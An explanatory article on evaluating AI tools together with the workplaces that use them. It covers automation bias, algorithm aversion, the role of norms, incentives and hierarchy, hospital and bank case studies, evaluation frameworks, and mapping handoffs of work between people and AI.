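# Sociotechnical evaluation of AI deployments: how norms, incentives and hierarchy shape whether people follow or challenge a tool

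## Why the same tool is obeyed in one workplace and ignored in another

A sociotechnical evaluation examines an AI tool together with the people who use it, the rules they work under and their chain of command. Engineers usually test a tool by itself, measuring how often its predictions are right and how fast it runs. Those tests are necessary, but they don't show what will happen once a nurse, a loan officer or a judge has the tool, because the same tool can produce quite different results in two workplaces.

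A well-measured example comes from the 1950s, when researchers compared two coal faces at neighbouring British pits. Both faces had the same seam, cutting technology and set of jobs. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and its own pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed a single team, rotated through the jobs and split one pay packet equally. Trist, Higgin and colleagues, in *Alternative Work Organizations*, put the conventional face at 78 percent of its potential output, after allowing for its worse haulage, and the composite face at 95 percent. Men missed 20 percent of their shifts on the conventional face and 8.2 percent on the composite one.

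A cutting machine gives no advice, so miners could not obey or ignore it the way a doctor can ignore an alert. One pair of mining faces also cannot show how large the effect usually is, and the researchers claimed only to have established its direction. Still, the two faces used machinery as similar as field conditions allow, and their results were very different.

### The coal mines and joint optimisation

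The comparison was part of a line of research that began in 1949 at the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for the study of groups and organisations. Britain had just nationalised its mines. Eric Trist, a founding member of the Institute, recalls in *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (1981) that productivity lagged behind mechanisation, absenteeism averaged 20 percent and men were leaving for the factories. Ken Bamforth, a former miner, was training at the Institute as a researcher. On a visit to his old colliery, he found a new seam where the men had organised the work in an unusual way.

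Before mechanisation, small groups of miners were responsible for the whole job of getting coal out. The mechanised "longwall" method opened one very long face and spread the job over three shifts. The first shift undercut the coal, drilled it and broke it with explosives; the second shovelled it onto a conveyor; the third moved the conveyor forward. Each man now had one task, and no group completed the whole cycle. Supervisors took over coordination, and in Trist's account their control became coercive. Problems on one shift also carried over to the next. On the conventional face described above, the men spent about a third of their time on side work, most of it extra work that one group had created for another.

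In the new seam, the miners had gone back to something like the old groups while keeping a higher level of mechanisation. They swapped roles and shifts among themselves with little supervision, and Trist remembers high output, few accidents and low absence. Trist and Bamforth's 1951 paper dealt with the conventional longwall instead, because the regional coal board objected to any mention of the new seam. The board feared that power would shift if groups ran themselves.

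The 1951 paper is therefore better evidence of what went wrong than of how to fix it. Guest, Knox and Warhurst (2022), in *Humanizing work in the digital age*, describe it as a study based on observation and interviews, and repeat the complaint that much of the early research involved plenty of action but little data. Firmer figures came later from the Durham coalfield, where Trist reports that self-organised teams produced 25 percent more than a matched coalface, with accidents, sickness and absenteeism halved. Historians also dispute how much damage the machines did. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, argue that the miners' autonomy survived new technologies and payment systems, and ended only when full automation brought surveillance. Their account is hard to reconcile with the idea that machinery alone broke up the teams, but it fits Trist's main claim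 that managers can choose how to organise work around a given technology.

Trist and Bamforth looked for the best match between the technical and social sides of a workplace. In the 1960s their colleague Fred Emery restated this as joint optimisation, which means designing the two together. Machines follow the laws of nature while people have their own purposes, and neither can mine coal or issue loans without the other. Perfecting only one part therefore makes the whole work less well than it could. Early practitioners did not always design both parts. Guest and colleagues cite a review of 134 American experiments in which 53 percent set up self-managing groups and only 16 percent changed any technology. An AI deployment can fail in the opposite way, when engineers keep tuning the model and nobody changes the workplace.

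### Following and challenging

Here, "the tool" means the AI system under evaluation, whether it predicts, recommends, decides or acts by itself. Its output is whatever it gives the user, such as a score, alert, recommendation, decision or proposed action. A deployment is the tool in use in a particular organisation, with that organisation's staff, rules and workflow.

People follow a tool when they act in line with its output, and challenge it when they question the output, reject it or take it to someone else. The most visible kind of challenge is overriding, which means acting differently from the output. A nurse who doubts an alert and rings the doctor has also challenged it, even if the doctor then follows it.

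Whether following is good depends on whether the output was right, which gives four cases:

| | The output is right | The output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user follows it | Appropriate use | Over-reliance |
| The user overrides it | Under-reliance | Appropriate override |

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, sort their experimental results into the same four categories. They also give an example of under-reliance. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

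The terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" describe what a user did without explaining why. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" invites misunderstanding of the causes, and so leads organisations to favour remedies, such as training, that do not address all of them. The warning is justified, because a clerk who never opened the file and a clerk whose manager forbids overrides may both follow the same wrong score, and a course on critical thinking will do little for the clerk who is forbidden to override it.

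### Two explanations from psychology

Psychologists offer one explanation for each kind of error. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Linda Skitka's group at the University of Illinois at Chicago studied it in an early experiment for NASA. Eighty students, each alone in a cubicle, flew a simple flight simulator and had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right.

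Skitka reports in *Automation* that when the aid gave no prompt on six events, students using it missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. On six other events, the aid gave a prompt that the instruments contradicted, and students made commission errors by obeying 3.92 of the six prompts. Students still did better overall with the aid, getting about 89 of the 100 events right, compared with about 84 without it. They estimated its reliability at about 82 percent, when it was actually 94 percent, so an inflated opinion of its accuracy does not explain why they followed the wrong prompts.

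Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm in favour of a person who does worse. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion* and ran five experiments to test whether watching an algorithm perform is one cause. In one experiment, 361 participants played the part of admissions officers and forecast how well business students would do. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Some had first watched the model make 15 forecasts and seen the true results. The model was more accurate than the participants, but those who had watched it were less likely to choose it. In a different task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, but watching the model still made people less likely to choose it. Watching a human make mistakes did not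 significantly reduce people's willingness to choose the human.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that this result concerns what happens after people see an algorithm err, though others have cited it as evidence about how often people use algorithms in general. Their own paper reports a preference for algorithmic over human judgment.

Neither tendency is equally strong in everyone. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them advice from an AI system or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. They also paid more attention to the adviser's record. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively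 tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the description made almost no difference to the public. The researchers suspect that military education is the reason but cannot prove it. Part of the gap may instead reflect the cadets' greater accuracy, since they scored 77 percent in the practice round and the public 52 percent, and people who are usually right have less reason to change their minds.

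Research on human-AI teaming, which treats a person and an AI system as a unit with a shared task, covers both errors. It studies how to divide the work, how well the person understands what the system can do, and whether the pair does better than either alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of this field, places algorithm aversion and automation bias at opposite ends of a single spectrum and attributes both to users not understanding the AI well enough to trust it appropriately. Kahn and colleagues keep the two more separate. In their account, a strong automation bias leaves little room for aversion, but the absence of that bias doesn't imply aversion. Their version is more useful to an evaluator because the same user can follow a wrong output in the morning and override a right one in the afternoon, and a single "trust" score would hide both errors.

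These explanations mostly leave out the pressures of the job. Skitka's students had no supervisor who wanted the queue cleared. Dietvorst's participants could lose at most a ten-dollar bonus, and none had a monthly target, colleagues who would hear about an override, or a lawsuit to fear if the forecast was wrong. If the cause lay mainly in individual minds, we would expect the large differences to be between people, but in dialysis care, for instance, clinics differ more than doctors do.

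Some experimental evidence suggests that incentives affect whether people follow a tool. In a follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants whose bonus required only a roughly correct forecast chose the model less often than participants whose bonus shrank as their average error grew, although both groups had the same task and model. The evidence on accountability is less clear. Mosier, Skitka and Heers varied how far pilots had to answer for their performance in a flight simulation, and it made no significant difference. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, whichever condition they were in, did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. But that finding came from a later analysis of the data, and it may be that conscientious pilots are the ones who report feeling accountable. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), a survey, shows that people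 apply different standards of accuracy to AI in the two settings. It lists accountability, norms and incentives among the possible reasons but tests none of them.

### Norms, incentives and hierarchy

Suppose a bank installs a tool that scores loan applications, and its officers almost never override a score. At least three factors besides the officers' own psychology could explain this.

A norm is a shared expectation about what colleagues do, or approve of, in a situation. If everyone in the office accepts the tool's score, a new officer will probably learn to do the same, though no rule requires it. People may conform partly to avoid regret. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) reports an experiment in which going against the prevailing norm increased the regret people associated with a decision, and relying on AI evoked more regret than relying on human advice. Whether a norm in favour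 of AI came from colleagues or from superiors made no significant difference, which suggests that a norm can influence people even when it doesn't come from their superiors.

An incentive is what a person stands to gain or lose by acting one way rather than another, in money, time, promotion or legal exposure. At the bank, accepting a score might take one click and overriding it might take a twenty-minute written justification, while the officer has thirty files to close by five o'clock. At the coal faces, incentives led men to leave extra work for others without meaning any harm. On the conventional face, the cuttermen were paid by the yard cut, so they did not much mind leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. The men who inherited such extra work did not object either, because the mine paid them for it. On the composite face, everybody's earnings depended on the whole team's output,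 and the men avoided making work for later shifts.

Hierarchy determines who may instruct whom and who has the final say in a case. A junior loan officer with no quota to worry about may be sure that a score is wrong but still let it stand, because only the branch manager can approve an override and the manager has already signed. Distance in rank also matters, because people far above the work may not see its problems. On the conventional coal face, the lowest official responsible for the whole production cycle was three ranks above the men at the face. He and the colliery manager regarded the seam as a normal, well-established operation, and neither saw how much of the working day was wasted.

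In a real office these causes overlap. The manager who signs the overrides often sets the quota too, and staff learn what is normal partly by noticing which overrides get signed. The causes still need different remedies, because dropping the quota helps an officer who had no time to object but not one who cannot get the required signature.

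## Deciding what to evaluate, when and by whom

Even a thorough test of the bank's scoring model would not show which of these causes is at work, or whether the officers' habits do any harm. Suppose the model gives the right answer, approve or decline, for 90 of every 100 applications. A test of the model alone would put its accuracy at 90 percent however the officers used it. If they follow every answer, the bank gets 90 decisions right. If they override 20 of them more or less at random, they will on average reverse 18 right answers and correct 2 wrong ones, which leaves 74 right decisions. If they override only 12 but choose well, correcting 8 of the 10 wrong answers and reversing 4 right ones, the bank gets 94 right.

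A system's results can also change once people start using it. In a small pilot, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the American standards agency, tested three chatbots, one for planning trips, one for planning meals and one for discussing television series without spoilers. It scored each for risk on a scale up to 10, using a fixed list of prompts and then ordinary people doing a task. The meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts and 2.80 with people, while the television chatbot scored 2.29 and then 4.29. The sizes of these gaps don't mean much, since the television chatbot's fixed list had only three prompts and the scores with people include the testers' own opinions. But the results give no reason to expect that a good score on fixed prompts will hold when people use the system. According to a summary by the news site ExecutiveGov, NIST's 2026 draft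 guidance on automated benchmarks similarly cautions that they work best on structured, stable tasks and less well when a person takes part.

### The unit: user, team or organisation

One person using the tool is the easiest unit to study, because an evaluator can give many people the same cases and compare them. This suits questions such as whether officers understand what a score means. But comparing officers within one branch cannot show the effect of a rule that applies to all of them. For example, if every override needs the manager's signature, the evaluator has to compare branches with different rules, or one branch before and after the rule changes.

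Studying a team shows what happens between people, including handoffs, when a task and its duties pass from one person or system to another. Wilson, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Designing for situated AI-human decision making*, evaluated a tool that helped British family-doctor practices sort patients' online requests. A patient filled in one of about 100 questionnaires, and the tool suggested which team should respond, by what means and how soon. Up to five people, including the patient, could be involved in one request. In some practices a rotating team of doctors sorted the requests, and in others administrative staff did so with clinical support. The developer had designed the screen for clinicians who concentrated on sorting, and it suited the practices that already worked that way. A study of a single type of user at one practice would have missed these differences in how practices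 worked and how well the tool suited them.

The whole organisation is the right unit to evaluate when the suspected causes are quotas, purchasing decisions or data that another department keeps. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) places the organisation between the individual workspace and society at large, and finds that research on human-centred AI mostly neglects this level. An organisation takes longer to study, in part because reading its rules is not enough. Herrmann points out that everyday practice only partly matches the regulations that management issues.

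A larger unit costs more, so a sensible rule is to pick the smallest one within which the suspected cause can vary.

### The moment: before purchase, in a pilot or in routine use

Before purchase, an organisation can refuse the tool with almost no loss, and the evaluator can record how people work without it. This record is easy to undervalue. To accommodate the triage tool, the practices replaced eight urgency labels, such as "24-hour" and "2-week", with three (urgent, soon and routine). Although each old label had a set equivalent among the new ones, Wilson and colleagues found that the proportion of cases in each category shifted significantly with no algorithm involved. An evaluator who compared only the old process with the finished deployment would have attributed the effect of the new labels to the AI.

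Nobody can observe before purchase how staff will treat a tool's outputs. A pilot shows this while there is still time to withdraw, but pilot sites are often unusual. The practices most involved in developing the triage tool handled large numbers of online requests every day, while at some later sites these requests were a very small part of the work. Routine use gives a truer picture of habits and workarounds, but by then the organisation has paid and staff have rearranged their work. Timetables can also slip. The practices were due to start in spring 2023 but started in late autumn, so the evaluators arrived in the busy winter months and had no time to study longer-term effects.

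### A hospital chatbot that passed its pilot

A successful pilot does not guarantee that a tool will last once it is used across a hospital. In *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, Yeow (2026) followed an AI chatbot that staff at a hospital in Southeast Asia used on their phones to look up rosters, drug information and clinical guidelines. In a pilot in the emergency department from May 2020 to mid-2021, the time needed to find roster information fell from two or three minutes to between five and ten seconds. The hospital, which has about 2,000 beds, launched the chatbot across its departments in December 2023 and shut it down in February 2025.

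Yeow's team held 16 interviews with doctors, nurses, pharmacists, the vendor and the hospital's innovation team, and checked the order of events against the minutes of 19 meetings. They looked for misalignments, or places where the chatbot did not fit the hospital's goals, people, processes or infrastructure.

Several problems existed from the start. Management had bought 1,000 licences for 6,000 staff and gave priority to senior physicians, many of whom saw no need for a chatbot because they could look things up on their office computers. Each department had to keep its own information up to date, which meant extra work for somebody who got no obvious benefit. The pharmacy had converted its data from Excel to PDF, and the chatbot could not extract answers from PDFs, so it sent users the whole file.

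Staff responded mostly by not using the tool. The innovation team then moved licences from inactive users to residents, nurses and others who were constantly on the move, and loaded the handbook residents needed. Licence activations and queries rose fourfold, so evaluators who stopped at this point would have reported a recovery.

But conditions at the hospital kept changing. The outside agency that ran the hospital's IT announced that every data upload needed its approval. Department representatives now had to fill in a form and became even less willing to update anything, while approvals fell behind. Around July 2024 the hospital moved its rosters to a new app, which could not connect to the chatbot for technical and regulatory reasons. People looked up rosters most, so many active users switched to the new app. Some departments had also begun to share files through an official mobile app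 that did much the same job as the chatbot. The innovation team compared costs with benefits and recommended closing its own project.

The case covers one hospital, and the researchers began interviewing three months after the launch, so they did not observe the pilot themselves. It also offers little evidence on whether people catch wrong outputs, because the staff's main choice was whether to open the chatbot at all. Yeow concedes that another theory might have brought out power relations between managers and clinical staff. The account still shows differences in power, since the innovation team could not make departments take part and the IT agency could hold up any upload.

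The pilot correctly showed that emergency doctors could find a roster faster, but it could not show who would maintain the data for a whole hospital or which systems the hospital would replace over the next few years. An evaluator could have asked the departments both questions before purchase. Yeow recommends forecasting technology changes and talking to regulators early.

### Problems that recur elsewhere

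Many of the same troubles turn up in other places. Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka (2026), in *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare*, drew on more than 100 hours of observation and 53 interviews at an English organisation that was introducing a tool to help prevent falls among older people. They also reviewed 22 long-term studies and held workshops with 15 practitioners. They arrived at eleven recurring problems, which they arranged by the point in a case at which each one appears:

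| Stage of the case | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Gathering data | Data arrive in inconsistent forms; the workplace spoils them, as when staff photograph eyes in a room that is too bright; law or ethics restricts access |
| Interpreting the output | Staff know something relevant that the tool leaves out; the tool predicts something other than what staff must decide; the output never reaches the person deciding |
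| Acting on it | Staff want to know causes, and the tool only predicts; using the tool exposes a conflict over values |
| Throughout | The tool disrupts existing communication; staff don't understand how it works; it creates extra work |

The list helps evaluators decide what to look for and can keep them from misreading the figures. In child welfare, for example, case workers may care most about immediate danger, while the tool predicts whether someone will refer the family again in the long run. A case worker who overrides a correct long-term prediction may therefore be judging immediate danger, even though the override looks like under-reliance.

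Reinmund and colleagues trace the eleven problems to design choices made by people far from the point of care, limits of the technology, and users' improvisation after launch. They call this explanation provisional. They also do not estimate how common each problem is, so evaluators should not assume that all eleven are equally likely.

### Methods and independence

Logs cover every case with little effort, but they record only clicks. A nurse who rings the doctor about an alert may leave no trace in them, and an accepted score looks the same whether or not the officer read the file. Observation can capture some of what logs miss, although people may behave differently with a stranger in the room. It is also difficult when a tool is little used. At some practices, Wilson and colleagues struggled to find any relevant activity to observe because the new features had not become part of normal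 work. Interviews are the best way to learn people's reasons, provided they feel free to give them.

Finding out what would happen under a different rule usually takes an experiment, such as letting some branches override without a signature. An evaluator can also make some outputs deliberately wrong and count how many of these errors users catch. Without a test of this kind, an evaluator may be unable to tell good decisions from fast ones. At the practices, the evaluators timed the work, tracked triage decisions and interviewed staff. They found possible time savings but no evidence of a change in accuracy, and they had no definitive record of the right answer for new cases.

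The evaluator's independence matters as much as the method. A vendor knows the tool best but has the most to lose from a bad result. An internal team has access and can get things changed, but its members may answer to the manager who bought the tool. Outsiders are freer to report failure but rely on the organisation for access and often for money. Wilson and colleagues worked at universities, but the health-service body that commissioned them framed the outputs, which limited their influence over what the evaluation produced. The hospital's innovation team, though internal, recommended ending its own project.

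Knowing who employs the evaluator is less useful than knowing who can change the questions, who can block the report and who will see data about named staff. If branch managers see each officer's overrides, officers will consider that when deciding whether to override the tool.

### What each framework makes the evaluator look at

Several published evaluation frameworks differ mostly in how far beyond the model they reach. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposes three layers: capability, which covers what the system produces by itself; human interaction, which covers what happens when people use it; and systemic impact, which covers its effects on institutions, the economy and society. These layers are useful for checking whether an evaluation has stopped too early. But a workplace with its own ranks and quotas doesn't fit well in either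 the human interaction or systemic impact layer, and an evaluator could study all three layers without asking who approves decisions to override the tool.

Selbst and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, worked from mistakes instead. They described five "traps" for designers who treat the model as separate from its surroundings:

- leaving the people who act on the output outside the boundary of the system (framing);
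- moving a tool to a new setting as though the setting made no difference (portability);
- reducing a contested idea such as fairness to a formula (formalism);
- overlooking how the tool changes the behaviour and values around it (ripple effect);
- assuming that the best solution involves technology at all (solutionism).

The triage developer fell into the portability trap by assuming that every practice could adopt the same workflow. Reinmund and colleagues object that such explanations attribute failure to designers' poor understanding of society and neglect what users do later. The objection seems fair, because even a designer who perfectly understood the hospital in 2020 could not have stopped it from replacing its roster system in 2024.

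The NASSS framework (nonadoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability), which Greenhalgh and colleagues published in 2017, deals better with that sort of change. An evaluator examines the medical condition, the technology, its value, the people adopting it, the organisation, the wider context and how all of these change over time. Wilson and colleagues had to extend the framework because it assumes a single organisation and a particular condition, while the triage tool served many practices and every complaint from ear infections to ingrowing toenails. The framework is also more useful for explaining why people abandon a tool than whether they follow it when it is wrong.

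NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is voluntary and meant for organisations that build or use AI. Its four functions are to govern, map, measure and manage risk, so it directs attention to who is responsible for a risk and how the organisation keeps track of it. The chatbot pilot belonged to a separate NIST programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which concentrates on measurement. ARIA combines tests of the model, attempts by people to break it, and field tests with ordinary users. However, the pilot's field testers were told to imagine planning a meal or a trip, so the pilot did not test how people use AI in a workplace.

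NASSS and the eleven recurring problems are therefore better guides than ARIA for deciding what to evaluate when the question is whether people follow or challenge a tool, but ARIA offers a model for collecting the data.

### Where NIST's work stands in late 2026

NIST is still revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which remains the published version. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. ARIA continues, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations.

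Newer documents leave more of the design to the organisation. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for an organisation to build a test around its own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The comment period closed on 6 October. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces another draft, released on 24 November and open for comment until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" usually means the difference an AI system makes to what people can do. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term NIST is adopting across its communications because of an executive order of 29 September, so a search of its site for "AI" may miss recent material.

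### The objection that such evaluations are slow, local and hard to compare

Yeow's study appeared in August 2026, almost eighteen months after the hospital shut down the chatbot, and it covers one product in one building. A buyer who must choose between two tools this month would get more from a leaderboard like the one NIST is building. Under a programme that NIST (2026) launched in July, developers submit models for testing on data they cannot see, and all results use the same measures. The agency intends to fully automate the process and cover hundreds of tasks and datasets, which is possible because no users take part.

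Academic publishing causes part of the delay. The hospital's innovation team could see for itself that few people used the chatbot, and an internal evaluator can report within weeks of the last interview. Local findings can also still be useful, since a bank that discovers its signature rule is suppressing good overrides can change the rule whether or not other banks have the same problem.

Studying a real workplace probably means losing some comparability. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners about randomised studies of people using AI, reports standard libraries of tasks as one emerging solution. With a shared set of cases, two hospitals could compare how often their staff catch the same wrong outputs. Comparing why staff catch or miss them would be harder, and a standard task may leave out the local pressures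 the evaluator set out to study.

Neither Wilson and colleagues nor Yeow reports what their evaluations cost, so it is still an assumption that such work pays for itself. The effort should at least depend on the stakes. A tool that declines people's loans warrants much more scrutiny than a roster chatbot, which may warrant a few days of questions before purchase.

### A scoping statement for one deployment

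Writing the choices down before collecting data makes it harder to change the question later to fit the results. The statement for the imaginary bank, with invented numbers, might read as follows.

A bank plans to give loan officers in twelve branches a tool that scores small-business applications and recommends approving or declining each one. Its risk committee will first run a pilot in four branches to decide whether to extend the tool to all twelve. Evaluators will find out whether officers follow right recommendations and challenge wrong ones and, where they do not, look for the cause in workload, the manager's control over overrides and the habits of the branch. They will study individual officers, branch teams and the credit department, which sets the quotas and keeps the data. They will not test the model's accuracy or its fairness to applicants, because another team does that, or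 study long-term loss of skills, because the pilot is too short. Before the bank signs a contract, they will ask the IT department which connected systems it expects to replace in the next two years, and ask each branch who will correct faulty data and when they will find the time. In the pilot, officers will work as they do now for four weeks, use the new screen without scores for four weeks, then see the scores for twelve, so that the evaluators can separate the effect of the screen from the effect of the tool. Two of the branches are busy and two are quiet, and none volunteered. For the last six weeks, one busy and one quiet branch will drop the manager's signature on overrides. Four branches are too few to prove that the signature matters, but a large difference would justify a bigger trial. The evaluators will collect logs of every application, watch each branch for two days in each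 period, and interview 24 people, including managers and credit department staff. Officers will also decide 40 past applications whose repayment history the bank knows, ten of them with deliberately wrong scores. They will know that the test contains errors but not where. Live cases cannot replace this test because a loan may take years to go bad and a declined applicant never gets the chance to repay. Two internal auditors and an outside researcher will do the work, and none of them reports to the head of lending, who chose the tool. The vendor may correct errors of fact but may not edit the report. Managers will see totals for their branch and never an individual's overrides. The committee and the staff will receive the report on the same day, within six weeks of the end of the pilot. The committee will not extend the tool if officers, on average, accept more than three of the ten wrong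 scores or override more than six of the thirty right ones. In either case the bank will first establish the cause, then change the quota, the signature rule, the screen or the training accordingly, and repeat the test with new cases.

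## Mapping who does what and who has the last word

The bank's scoping statement assumes that branch managers sign every override. In a real organisation, evaluators would have to check whether they do, and the answer might differ between branches. One manager might read each case before signing, while another might sign a week's overrides in one batch. Evaluators therefore need to map the work and record who can settle a disagreement at each step before they measure how often people follow a tool.

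### Drawing the map

The mapping begins with two lists of functions, the things somebody or something has to do before a case is finished. One list covers the work before the tool arrives and the other covers the work afterwards. At the bank, "assess the application" is too coarse an entry and is better split into checking the income figures, noticing what the form leaves out, deciding, telling the applicant, and answering for the loan if it goes bad. The functions nobody wrote down are the easiest to lose. An officer who reads every file from one town may notice that several applicants depend on the same struggling employer, but a tool that scores each file separately won't. The tool also creates new functions, such as correcting the data behind a score, and these often fall to somebody whose job description doesn't mention them.

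The next step is to mark each handoff by recording who had the function, who or what has it now, and which powers and duties moved with it. Powers and duties don't always move together. For example, a tool may take over the decision on a loan while the loan officer still has to explain it to the applicant.

Each function needs its own entry, because "automated" and "under human control" can both be true of the same organisation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a paper on delegating AI companies' research to AI agents, divides that research into carrying out the work, reviewing it and making decisions. At Anthropic, AI writes more than 90 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. Automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. People still make the most consequential decisions,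 such as whether to release a model. The company could truthfully say that humans have the last word, but those humans depend on AI for most of what they know about the work. These figures come from voluntary reports, and each company counts in its own way, so they show how unevenly functions can be handed to AI but are a poor basis for comparing companies.

The third step is to watch people work and compare what they do with the written procedure. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, suggest borrowing a method from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how people organise shared activities. Ostrom looked for "rules in use", the dos and don'ts that people learn on the job and may never see on paper. She sorted them into seven kinds, of which four are especially useful here:

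- position rules, about which actions go with which job;
- boundary rules, about who may enter or leave a position, for example by gaining a licence;
- aggregation rules, about how several people's views become one decision;
- information rules, about who knows what.

Morgan and colleagues apply these to hospitals in England and Wales and conclude that teams usually share the oversight that AI policies assign to a single "human in the loop". A named consultant is responsible for each admitted patient, but other professionals can remain liable for their own part of a joint decision. Seniors check juniors by questioning them, but the authority gradient, the difference in rank that makes juniors reluctant to contradict seniors, can stop juniors from passing information up. The paper is a sketch based on published literature and a few studies of AI in use, so it is more useful as a source of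 questions than of findings.

Evaluators usually learn more about the rules in use by asking about a real case than by asking about the rules. An officer asked "May you override the score?" may just recite the manual, which is harder to do when the question is "When did somebody last override it, and what happened next?" Evaluators should ask people of different ranks this second question separately and check their answers against the logs. If nobody can remember an override, the tool may be very good, or people may be afraid to challenge it.

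Finally, evaluators should record who issues each decision, who may override it, who must justify departing from the tool's output, and who bears the consequences if the decision turns out badly. They should answer each question twice, once according to the written rules and once according to actual practice.

A useful map also records whether the person who is supposed to catch errors has the information and time to do so. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, use the term "oversight asymmetry" for cases where a reviewer must check an output but lacks the knowledge, time or authority to do it properly. They developed the idea from 64 Reddit threads in nursing and other health communities, so it still needs testing in workplaces. Their definition sensibly requires more than a heavy workload or a duty to check. A junior nurse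 who cannot overrule a tool but can quickly reach someone with that authority may be part of an arrangement that works well.

### Why a part that does the same job can change the system

In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum argue that replacing one component of a system with another that performs the same function can still alter the system's ethics and politics. They developed the handoff model to challenge the assumption that listing functions is unnecessary when a tool does exactly what a person used to do.

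Phone locks are one of their examples. A fingerprint reader keeps strangers out, as a passcode does, but it changes the threats and the manufacturer's responsibilities. A stranger can press a sleeping owner's finger to the reader, and an owner whose fingerprint leaks cannot choose a new one. The owner also depends on the manufacturer to store and match the print safely.

An evaluator using the model examines five elements. The function is what the system does, including the smaller jobs of its parts. The components are the people and technologies involved. The evaluator then looks at which components act on each other and at the mode, or how they do so. The trigger is the reason for the change.

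Mode is the least familiar of these and the most likely to be left out of a list of functions. Suppose a branch manager wants to stop officers from approving a certain kind of loan. The manager could persuade them, order them to stop, or have the software disable the "approve" button. All three stop the loan, but officers can argue with the manager only in the first two cases.

The map of who does what can also differ between versions of the same technology. *Through the Handoff Lens* (Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum, 2019) compares fully driverless cars, cars that assist a driver, and cars connected to each other and to a network. People often call all three "autonomous vehicles", but each distributes control differently, with different consequences for the occupant's privacy, autonomy and responsibility.

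The model is useful for finding changes that somebody should then judge. It does not measure these changes or show whether they are improvements.

### The US census and differential privacy

*Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) applies the model to the US Census Bureau. The Bureau must by law keep individual answers confidential, but the tables it publishes are so detailed that an outsider might combine them to identify people. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and gender were enough to identify almost 90 percent of respondents to the 1990 census. The Bureau therefore alters its data before publication, and for the 2020 census it began using differential privacy to do so. Differential privacy is a mathematical method, not an AI system, but it took over work that experts used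 to do by judgement.

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person. A method satisfies the definition if, for any two versions of the census data that differ only in one person's record, the probability of any given result under one version is at most e^ε times its probability under the other. The number ε, or epsilon, measures the loss of privacy. When ε is 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by only about 11 percent, so the result reveals very little about that person. When ε is 5, one can be 148 times the other.

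The method does this by adding random noise. In the simplest version, for a single count of people, the average error is 1/ε, which is ten people when ε is 0.1 and a fifth of a person when ε is 5. An error of ten hardly matters for a state, but it could make the figure for a block of forty people useless. The Bureau's system is more complicated but has the same tradeoff between accuracy and privacy. Somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, because that can't be derived from the mathematics.

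The Bureau presented the change as a better way to perform the same function. Abdu and colleagues found that a good deal else had changed:

| | Earlier censuses | 2020 census |
|---|---|---|
| How the Bureau protects answers | Staff swap individual records and withhold some tables | Software adds noise, then turns the results into whole numbers of zero or more |
| Whose expertise counts most | Statisticians | Computer scientists |
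| What the experts decide | Many detailed questions about what to swap or withhold | Fewer, more abstract questions, above all the size of ε and how to divide it among the data |
| What the public may know | Very little, because the details would help an attacker | The method and its code |
| How the Bureau knows it works | Its own experts assess the protection afterwards | A mathematical guarantee sets the limit in advance |
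| Which population totals stay exact | Totals for states and for areas as small as a block | Totals for states |

Many demographers and advocates who knew the census well could no longer follow this part of it with confidence. The Bureau tried to include them through six sets of demonstration data, workshops, videos and consultations with tribal leaders. Some of these efforts influenced its decisions. At one workshop, users found that the data was distorted by the step that removes impossible results, such as a place with -48.12 residents. The Bureau accepted that the system needed structural changes. It also raised ε far above its earlier proposals after hearing from users.

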